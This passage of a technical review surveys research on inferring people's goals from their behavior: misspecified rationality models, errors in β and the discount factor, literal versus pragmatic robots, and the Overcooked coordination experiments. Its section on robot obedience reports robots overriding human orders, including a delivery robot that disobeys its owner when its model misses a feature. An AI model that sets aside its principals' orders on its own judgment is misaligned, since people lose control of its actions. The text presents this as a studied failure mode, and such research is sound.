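Theorem 3 averages over the data that the person would really produce, and it adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Plotted against the reward parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward everywhere, by at least some amount *c*. Then

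$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\hat\pi_H(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where θ with a hat is the inferred value and the average on the right is over the states *s* that the person visits.

One step of the published proof treats the actions as if the person had chosen them under the inferred reward, but with plenty of data a shorter argument gives the same bound. At the true θ, the model fits the person's actions worse than their own policy does, and the average shortfall in log-likelihood is the KL divergence. No value of θ can make the model fit better than the person's own policy, so the inferred value fits better than the true one by at most that shortfall. If the two values are a distance *d* apart, log-concavity means the true one fits worse by at least *cd*²/2, so *d*² is at most 2/*c* times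 the divergence. This argument requires log-concavity only of the model, which the designer chooses, and not of the person's policy.

The bound is on the squared error, so the error itself shrinks more slowly than the divergence. If *c* is 1, an average divergence of 0.02 allows a typical error of 0.2. To halve that error, the designer must cut the divergence by a factor of four, to 0.005.

### How much the second theorem promises

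Hong and colleagues defend log-concavity with the example that someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the condition holds over any limited range of values, but *c* can be very small. With β = 1 and θ as the difference in value between the options, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of choosing the better option. If *p* is 50%, the factor 2/*c* is 8. If the possible values of θ include one where *p* is 99%, the factor is at least 202, and at 99.9% it is about 2,000. The guarantee is weakest when people may choose very reliably, because a reliable choice shows which option is better but gives little information about how much better.

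The condition can fail when a person plans over several steps. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which a step up leads toward rewards worth θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A move up is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of θ, and a learner that observes it may infer the wrong one.

They also derive upper limits on the KL divergence for particular biases, but these are very loose. If the person misjudges the probabilities of what happens next by a total of at most Δ, the limit in their test environment is 75,000 × Δ. An error of 0.001 would allow a divergence of 75, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

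The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. In some runs the person underestimated that risk, and in others they cared too little about the future. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. When the divergence was small, the error in the inferred value was also small. The same pattern appeared in a game where players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is.

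For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the landing game and cloned their pooled behavior. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model in steps from near-optimal play to the clone, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. But the learner had to infer only one number, and each step brought the model closer to the correct one. A designer who builds in a bias that people don't have may not see this steady improvement, and a model that predicts people's behavior better can even lead to worse inferences about their goals.

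### Which errors a model can absorb

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors each common model of behavior tolerates if the learner has unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

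A model that assumes people pursue their goals flawlessly tolerates no errors under either standard. The Boltzmann-rational model is much more tolerant under the weaker standard. It gives the right optimal policies for anyone who, in every situation, takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The tea drinker fits this description, but her assistant stocked the wrong drink because it could consider only two goals. If it could also have considered a moderate preference for tea, it would have found one for which the model predicts tea on 90% of mornings, and stocked the right drink. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β.

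None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, because designers often pick the discount factor arbitrarily. Suppose a person's reward includes 990 points for entering a room and a loss of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 points now, so the two cancel and have no effect on behavior. A learner that assumes 0.99 therefore can't tell whether the reward includes them. With the correct factor of 0.98, the later loss counts for only 980 points, so entering the room is worth 10. These amounts could be a thousand times larger, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the error in the reward arbitrarily large.

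This result is compatible with the grid-world experiments, in which too steep a discount did only gradual harm, because the learner there had to infer only the value of the goal. Rewards for entering and leaving rooms were not among its candidates. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove such counterexamples. In practice, the harm from a wrong model of behavior therefore depends partly on how much the learner's designer already knows about the person's goals.

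The 2022 results also treat a nearly right reward as wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured how differently two rewards rank policies. They still concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They criticize Hong and colleagues for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined, for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for measuring distance between parameters. Parameter distance is a poor measure because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the parameters greatly without changing any preference, and two rewards close to zero can have almost identical parameters but rank all policies in opposite orders.

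A learner might try to avoid the problem by inferring the person's goal and biases together from the same behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner which favors simple explanations will always find some degenerate ones. For example, a person who perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and gets every decision backward.

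### Options the person never considered

A model that correctly describes how people choose can still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

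Suppose the robot is trying to infer whether a shopper values the cheap pack 2 units more than the flashy pack, or the reverse. With β = 1, each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by about 7.4. Ten such purchases multiply the odds by almost 500 million. A robot that knew the shopper had noticed only the flashy pack each time would have learned nothing from these purchases about which pack the shopper prefers.

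Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grid worlds with lava, and measured how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set of options. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tried. They also proved that some errors cancel out on average. This happens when the person would make the same choice from the robot's assumed set as from their own, and the case with the two sets swapped is equally likely, because each harmful error is then offset by an equally helpful one.

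The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person and also left out options that the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included all of the person's options plus the unavailable best one. The largest loss was nearly 25. In one case, the person had only bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative that the robot considered was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes with more lava.

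Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. That should avoid the worst reversals, but it would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot mistakenly included an option that the shopper hadn't noticed.

### When a known bias helps

Although a wrong model of a bias does so much harm, biased people can be better to learn from than unbiased ones if the learner models their biases correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. With enough data, every type of bias but one had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias that distorted how people perceive gains and losses.

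A person who acts optimally can reveal little about their goals, because different goals may lead to the same best plan. In one grid, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether a smaller reward elsewhere is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so a learner that knows about the myopia can tell whether that reward is worth 1 or nothing.

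The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preference. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed. From the long planner, the learner gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. From the driver who planned three steps ahead, it gave about 50%. (These are geometric averages, converted from the log loss that Chan and colleagues report.)

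The advantage disappears if the learner does not know about the bias. Suppose a myopic walker goes to a reward worth 1 because the one worth 4 is too far ahead for them to consider, and the learner assumes, as Chan and colleagues did, that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. If we treat the walk as a single choice, its probability under the learner's model is about one in 10 trillion with the true rewards, but 50% if both rewards are worth 4. The learner therefore favors equal rewards over the truth by about 5 trillion to 1.

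Across the random environments and the driving task, the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality was larger than the differences between correctly modeled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial beliefs. But part of this harm may come from the high β, since with β = 1 the walker's choice would favor equal rewards by only about 11 to 1.

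### Overestimating and underestimating beta

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found a case in which a wrong β does no harm. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer how much the person cares about various features of each action. If the robot acts on the best-fitting preferences, its assumed β makes no difference, because halving β, for example, doubles the estimated strength of every preference and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. β does matter if the robot instead averages over all plausible preferences. Its prior beliefs include how strong preferences usually are, so β affects how much weight it gives the orders relative to the prior.

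*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) found that, for robots that average in this way, overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it. If a person picks an option worth 1 unit less than the best, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most 37% when the robot assumes β = 1, and at most 0.005% when it assumes β = 10. With the higher β, a single mistake by the person can therefore lead the robot to rule out the true reward. A robot that assumes too low a β learns more slowly but can still correct its estimate.

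Ghosal and colleagues also argue that assuming a low β is safe when the person never errs, because the true reward is still among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. When it is included, rewards with larger gaps between options fit a flawless choice better, so a robot that underestimates β will tend to overestimate how much the person cares. Assuming too low a β can also lead a robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people compared options very reliably but gave poor demonstrations. A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and asked for them too rarely.

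A designer can fit β to a person's responses on tasks where the goal is known, instead of guessing it. In the simulations, five responses on each of four such tasks were enough for the robot to do about as well as it did with the true β. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations given through an awkward interface, but it made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy.

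### Obeying when the model may be wrong

The robot that Milli and colleagues studied can also refuse an order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the optimal robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it gains by overriding some of the mistakes. If the model is wrong, the robot may override correct orders.

The most damaging error in the simulations was to leave out something the person cared about. Suppose a delivery robot considers speed and distance but not noise. When its owner sends it the long way around at night to avoid waking people, it treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route past the bedrooms. Robots with missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but after enough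 orders they did as well as a robot with the correct features.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. A robot that acts on the best-fitting preferences should follow a person's first order as long as some set of preferences makes that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have followed each order if that were the only one it had received. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were missing.

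### Noisy optimality as a default

Assuming that a person pursues a goal noisily is much safer than assuming they pursue it flawlessly, provided that β is fitted to data or set low. The noisy model can account for accidents and for biases that leave the best action the most common one. It fails when people reliably choose the worse option, as the myopic walker does.

In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β improved inference about myopic people and about people who judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment, but not about people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Even when fitting β helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the true bias.

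A rough model of the bias may close part of that gap. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that assumed one form of myopia when the person had another did better too. But they fixed β at 10 in their Boltzmann-rational model, and neither group compared a rough model of a bias with a fitted β. Chan and colleagues also tested the wrong type of bias only with those two forms of myopia. The case for replacing noisy optimality is therefore strongest when a designer has good evidence of which way people err. Without that evidence, a cautious β is the better default, and an assistant that can't explain someone's behavior under any plausible goal should give that behavior little weight.

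## Assistance games: assuming people teach or assuming they just act

The learners in the last section watched people who ignored them. Someone who knows that an assistant is trying to learn from them may behave differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a beginner to prepare a chicken. The cook may make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat, to signal that raw meat shouldn't touch other food. In an assistance game, the person has a good reason to teach, because the assistant's mistakes harm both players. The assistant must interpret what it sees as either ordinary behavior or a lesson, and either interpretation can be wrong.

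### Walking on the grass

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two interpretations with a small example. A robot knows that it may use the pavement but starts with even odds on whether it may walk on the grass. It then watches a person for whom both routes are equally convenient.

A literal human only wants to get where she is going. If the grass is allowed, she takes each route half the time, and if it is forbidden, she takes the pavement. The literal robot assumes people behave like this. If it sees her on the grass, it concludes the grass is allowed. If it sees her on the pavement, it puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at two-thirds, because she is twice as likely to take the pavement when the grass is forbidden.

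A pedagogic human anticipates these inferences. If the grass is allowed, she always walks on it, because taking the pavement would mislead the literal robot. The pragmatic robot, which Milli and Dragan call the pedagogic robot, expects people to teach this way, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is forbidden.

The recursion could continue with a human who teaches the pragmatic robot, a robot that expects this, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which brought these two roles into assistance games, draws on a theory of teaching that avoids this regress. The theory solves for a fixed point, where the teacher's best signal and the learner's best interpretation match.

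The literal robot assumes the person acts near-optimally, pursuing a goal with some noise. The pragmatic robot's model counts as fitted because it specifies how the person reasons about the robot. To compare the two, suppose we score each robot's final belief as 1 minus the square of the probability it gave to the wrong answer. A robot with the right model of the person then gets the best average score by reporting its actual belief.

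| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic robot does better with a teacher and worse with someone who is just walking. If a literal human happens to take the pavement past a lawn that is open to everyone, the pragmatic robot becomes certain that the lawn isn't open to everyone.

### A ranking in three steps

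Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations come out in the same order in every common-payoff game, apart from possible ties. Write *H*₀ and *H*₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, *R*₀ and *R*₁ for the literal and pragmatic robot, and *U* for the shared payoff. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. *R*₀ is the best response to *H*₀, so no other robot does better with a literal human.
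2. *H*₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as *H*₀ does, by the definition of a pedagogic human.
3. *R*₁ is the best response to *H*₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic human.

The first and third steps assume that each robot has an exact model of its intended partner and computes the best response to it. The second step assumes only that the person's teaching leaves the literal robot no worse off than if she had just acted. She doesn't have to teach well, but even this weaker assumption can fail if she misunderstands how the robot learns.

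The ranking implies that a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone just acting does at least as well as one that makes the opposite mistake. On the lawn, the first scores 0.94 and the second 0.75. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal interpretation is more robust.

That conclusion covers only two mistakes. The proof does not rank other models, such as one that is unsure whether the person is teaching. It also compares robots with different partners, so part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.75 comes from the teacher giving any robot more information.

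A designer can choose the robot but not the person. The pragmatic robot does about 0.06 better than the literal one with a pedagogic human and about 0.08 worse with a literal human, so it has the better average if more than 60% of people teach. This break-even share could be much higher or lower in another task, because the ranking doesn't fix the relative size of the gain and the loss. The ranking is enough for a designer who cares only about the worse of the two cases. That designer would choose the literal robot, because both robots do worst with a literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one there.

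### Sixty people and three colors of tile

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. Sixty people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or lost the participant 2 points when stepped on, so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colors were safe. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group heard that a second person would watch their route, work out which colors were safe, and use this knowledge in a different grid. They also heard that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

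Ho and colleagues found that people who were trying to teach stepped on a greater variety of safe colors than people who were just doing the task, and often looped back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Teaching didn't measurably reduce the points they earned. It also helped a standard learning algorithm that assumed nobody was teaching, as the second step of the proof would predict.

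Milli and Dragan had each robot infer the most probable of the eight reward functions from a route. The pragmatic robot with people who were just acting did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, which agrees with the theory. The theory also predicted that the pragmatic robot would do better than the literal one when people were trying to teach. Instead, it did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

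The pragmatic robot had an advantage when simulated teachers produced the routes, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from the model. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) had already chosen the model's settings, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, so that simulated routes would resemble the ones people took in this same experiment.

Human observers seem to cope better with the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues showed the recorded routes to new participants and told some of them that the person was trying to show which colors were safe. The odds of judging a color correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the person was teaching, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told to expect a lesson. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), which gives a fuller analysis, found no significant interaction between the two effects, so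 there was no sign that expecting a lesson made observers less accurate when the person was just acting.

Ho and colleagues also report a broadly similar pattern for literal and pragmatic computer observers that watched the same routes. Ho and colleagues scored each color separately, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if all three colors were right. The pragmatic robot's poor result may therefore depend partly on the scoring.

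### Teachers who don't always teach

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people asked to teach were not really teaching. They checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better fitted each person's routes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just acting, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

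They also modeled each person as following the pedagogic model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. The best single value of α for the whole group was 0.5, and the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate with people simulated this way. Estimating α separately for each person showed that some people taught much more than others, and when the simulation included this variation, the robot's accuracy fell to 90% again.

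Even a model with α at 0.01 or 0.99 predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model. A likely reason is that each pure model gives a near-zero probability to some of the moves people made, as the assistant's model did to the tea drinker's occasional coffee. Adding 1% of the other model prevents this.

Mixed behavior explains only part of the pragmatic robot's failure. In the simulations, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot, but with real teachers it did not. Milli and Dragan also gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which described the teachers much better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They conclude that people depart from the model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to those departures too.

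The difference may arise partly because the pragmatic robot draws strong conclusions from behavior that people didn't intend as a signal. In the lawn example, it treats a walk on the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden. If the person was distracted, or the grass was wet, the robot becomes certain of something false. The literal robot would only have raised its probability that the grass is forbidden from one-half to two-thirds.

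### Better predictions and worse inferences

A better description of the teachers did not help the robot learn from them. Milli and Dragan show with an example that a model can predict behavior better and still infer goals worse. In a kitchen version of their example, nine people each want either tea or juice, and an assistant sees only where they go first.

| | Kettle | Cupboard | Fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
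| Three people who want tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people who want juice | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In two models, tea drinkers go to the kettle two-thirds of the time and to the cupboard otherwise. The first model correctly has juice drinkers going to the fridge two-thirds of the time and to the cupboard otherwise, while the second swaps these proportions. The first model therefore predicts behavior better, and gives the nine observed moves four times the probability that the second does.

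The assistant, however, has to work backward from the move to the drink. Under both models, a visit to the kettle or the fridge settles the question, so only the three cupboard visits matter. With even prior odds, the first model gives tea and juice 50% each after a cupboard visit. The probability it assigns to all three correct answers is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second model gives juice two-thirds, so it assigns them

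$$\frac13\times\left(\frac23\right)^2\approx 0.148$$

and it is better at inferring what people want. (The published proof has a cube where the square should be. That would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but only two of the people who went to the cupboard wanted juice.)

The second model does better here because its error offsets an error in the assistant's prior. The prior gives tea and juice even odds, but twice as many of these people want juice, and the second model happens to shift the assistant's beliefs toward juice. If the prior gave juice a two-thirds chance, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128.

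Even when the prior is right, a model that predicts behavior better can also be worse at inferring goals, because much of what people do has nothing to do with their goals. Suppose that tea drinkers turn left 80% of the time and juice drinkers 20%, and that nine people in ten open the door with their right hand, whatever they drink. One model is right about the hands but predicts that everyone turns left half the time. The other is right about the turns but predicts that people use each hand half the time. The first predicts behavior better, since its average log-likelihood per person is 0.19 below that of a perfect model, while the second's is 0.37 below. But the first can't tell tea drinkers from juice drinkers at all, because it predicts the same behavior for both.

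A designer could fit the model directly to recover known goals. Milli and Dragan point out that this objective is harder to optimize, because the probability of one goal depends on what the model predicts for all the others.

### Advice about mushrooms

An experiment with language supported the pragmatic interpretation. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, but the adviser could see only the first. The adviser could either name a mushroom to take or state the value of a feature, such as spots.

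A literal listener picked the mushroom that the adviser named, chose at random if it wasn't there, and took statements about features at face value. A pragmatic listener inferred what the adviser must value to have given this advice, taking into account how many patches the adviser had in mind. Sumers and colleagues measured how well each listener would choose across all possible patches.

| Listener | Average reward |
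|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the advice | 0.94 |

Sumers and colleagues present the last listener, which infers how many patches the tourist will visit, as an answer to Milli and Dragan's warning. Advisers tended to name a mushroom when the tourist had one patch to visit and to describe features when there were more, so a listener could infer from the form of the advice how widely it was meant to apply. Inferring the number of patches worked slightly better than knowing it, because people did not follow the theory exactly. The listeners that always assumed the same number of patches also beat the literal one. But in the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a pragmatic listener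 that assumed the advice should apply more widely than the speaker intended did worse than a literal listener.

The experiment challenges Milli and Dragan less than the table suggests. All the advisers were trying to help, so the pragmatic listeners were never tested with someone who was just acting. The literal listener was also much cruder than the literal robot on the lawn, because it learned nothing about the adviser's preferences when told which mushroom to take. The pragmatic listeners' gain came entirely from such instructions, where it averaged 0.42.

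On statements about features, the pragmatic listener that inferred the number of patches did 0.07 worse than the literal one. The pragmatic listener's model allowed for advisers who exaggerate if this would lead the tourist to better mushrooms, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Real advisers almost always told the truth. Reading statements literally therefore worked better when they already contained the information and the model of the speaker was wrong.

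*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) is another apparent counterexample, but it uses the word "pragmatic" differently. Its pragmatic learners were trained to predict their own goals better. In simulations, they did much better than literal learners even when the demonstrator was not teaching. With few demonstrations, a score combining inferring the goal and reaching it was 0.52 for pragmatic learners and 0.15 for literal ones. The result does not test what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that it is being taught.

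### When no single action can correct the robot

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac replied that the literal robot has a weakness that Milli and Dragan's argument does not account for. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The compact shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

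Suppose the person wants the compact shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability of *b*, and puts a block at the side. The literal robot assumes that someone who wants the compact shape always does this, and that someone who wants the tall shape does it half the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the compact shape becomes

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

The calculation is the same as for the walk on the pavement, where *b* was one-half and the answer was two-thirds. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, because the robot's belief can't exceed it no matter how rational the robot assumes the person is.

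If *b* is below one-third, the ceiling is below one-half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts the last block at the side, so the person gets the shape they didn't want whatever they do.

The pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to start with the block on top, because this makes the goal clear without losing any reward. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the compact shape, whatever its prior, and the person can correct it in one move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot achieve the best possible joint result whenever each goal has its own signal and signaling loses no reward. In such games, the pragmatic robot expects an expert who coordinates with it.

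This result holds in the limit where the robot assumes a perfectly rational person. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the robot's own β is 1. In Lazarski and Fisac's model, someone who wants the tall shape then gains only about 0.2 points by starting with the block on top. If the robot assumes that people have a β of 10, a block at the side raises its belief in the compact shape from 10% to 48%, and it still builds the tall one. With an assumed β of 20, its belief rises to 86%, while the literal robot's belief can't rise above 18%.

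The ceiling also applies only to a single observation. If a longer task let the person repeat an equally informative choice, each repetition would double the literal robot's odds, and four repetitions would raise a probability of 10% above one-half. Here each player has only one block left, so the person can't repeat the choice.

### Wrong about teaching or wrong about goals

Lazarski and Fisac computed how the two robots' beliefs change for a range of priors and values of β, but they did not test either robot with people or pair the pragmatic robot with a literal human. The payoffs in their example are enough to work out the missing comparison. The average scores below assume that people want the compact shape one time in ten, that the robot's prior is correct, and that both players are fully rational.

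| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Literal human | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds here too. A literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the compact one. For any *b* below one-third, a literal human earns less with the pragmatic robot, 1 + *b*, than with the literal one, 2(1 − *b*).

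The pragmatic robot does better on average only if the share of people who teach is above (1 − 3*b*)/(1 − *b*), which is 78% when *b* is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.2 and 14% when it is 0.3. In the tile experiment, 70.0% of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model, which would be too few in the first case but enough in the other two. Even a group of people who are trying to teach may therefore not meet the requirement, although people might teach more or less reliably with blocks than with tiles.

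Lazarski and Fisac's reply is stronger when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot assumes a 10% chance that a user wants the compact shape, but users want it half the time. The literal robot averages 1 point with either kind of human, because it always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot averages 1.5 with literal humans and 2 with pedagogic ones. It does better than the literal robot even with people who never teach, as long as they want the compact shape more than a third of the time. These results don't contradict Milli and Dragan's proof, which assumes that the robot's prior is correct.

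The pragmatic robot is therefore less vulnerable to a wrong prior about what people want, but it depends more on how they signal it. The literal robot fails people whose goals are unlikely under its prior, and in the block task they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot fails people who have the expected goal but happen to start at the side, though they can avoid this by learning to start with the block on top.

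An assistant that learns from recordings of people who didn't know it was watching should interpret them literally, since they had no reason to teach. The colored-tile results suggest it should also do so when people are trying to teach but nobody has checked the model of how they teach. The case for a pragmatic assistant is strongest when signals take little effort to give, users can learn what the signals mean, and the designer has little confidence in the assistant's prior.

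## Simulated and human partners in cooperative cooking and building games

The robots in the tile and block tasks had to interpret only a few moves. In a longer shared task, an agent must also stay out of its partner's way and divide up the work, so an error in its model of the partner can affect hundreds of later steps. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

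The five kitchens are difficult in different ways. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other, and in Asymmetric Advantages each is better placed for some jobs than others. In Coordination Ring they have to agree on which way to go around a loop. In Forced Coordination neither cook can deliver a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit the best plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

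### Two clones from the same games

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and randomly split the games into two groups. They used behavior cloning to fit one model of human play to each group. Agents could use the first model, the training clone, to plan or to practice. The researchers scored the agents by pairing them with the second model, the test clone, in place of a person.

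The two clones came from the same kind of players and used the same kind of network, so they probably differed less from each other than either did from a new person. The researchers fitted five clones to each group and picked a pair in which the test clone scored slightly higher, because they expected a model of a person to play a little worse than the person.

Three of the agents assumed that their partner was an expert who would coordinate with them. One learned by self-play, and another learned in a population of three agents that trained with one another. The third, a joint planner, computed the best plan for both cooks, took the first step of its own half, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. Suppose the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the agent delivers a finished soup, but the person is about to pick up a dish and deliver the soup themselves. The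 joint planner expects the person to turn around for the onion, so it goes to get a dish too.

Two other agents, a planner and a reinforcement learner, used the training clone as their partner model. The planner searched for the best response to it, and the reinforcement learner practiced with it. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues also built a version of each agent that used the test clone instead, which gave it an exact model of its partner.

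### How the planner got stuck

Planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. They ran each game for 100 steps and multiplied the score by four. The joint planner did very well with a copy of itself but much worse with the test clone, largely because it expected its partner to move efficiently and the clone was much slower. A planner with an exact model of the clone did better with it than the joint planner did.

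The planner with the training clone often got stuck in a loop with its partner for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Herben (2023) reran the experiment in a bachelor's thesis, *The Effects of Heuristic Optimisations on Planning Algorithms Within Cooperative AI*, and notes that this planner scored zero on half of the original evaluations. A single soup would have counted for 80 points after the multiplication, so a score of zero means that the two cooks delivered no soup in 100 steps.

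The loops arose because Carroll and colleagues had removed the randomness from both clones to make planning feasible, so each clone always took its most probable action. Suppose that in some situation the training clone gives a 51% chance that a cook will step aside, and the test clone gives 49%. These predictions are almost identical, but the training clone will always step aside and the test clone never will.

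The two cooks are then stuck, like the robot and the person who each waited for the other in the narrow passage. If the test clone had kept its 49% chance of stepping aside on each step, it would have had about a 3% chance of still being in the way after five steps.

The clones had a rule for such cases, which made them act randomly after three steps in the same position. Herben found that the planner could not account for this rule because its search jumped between possible futures, so the clone inside it had no reliable record of its own recent moves. When Herben gave the clone that record, the planner's score rose or stayed the same in every case tested, though the tests covered only one kitchen and half of the trials in another.

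The size of the planner's loss is uncertain. In Herben's 400-step reruns, the planner with the training clone did about as well as the one with the exact model. In 100-step games, a gap reappeared in one of the two kitchens. The joint planner did very badly in Cramped Room, because both cooks picked up an onion when neither could use it and the agents had no way to put anything down. Van Veen's *Coupled and Model-based cooperative planning in Overcooked AI*, another student project at the same university, reports results that match the original ones for both fitted planners, but the joint planner's scores were inconsistent because of collisions. A single deadlock can decide a whole game, so these experiments show that a nearly correct model can lead to a total loss, but they are a poor guide to how often it will.

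### Why the learner did better with the same model

The reinforcement learner had the same imperfect model as the planner and kept much of the model's benefit. When paired with the test clone, it scored higher than the self-play and population agents, which struggled to match a plain clone in the agent's role. It scored lower than the learner that had practiced with the test clone itself, and Carroll and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between the two clones.

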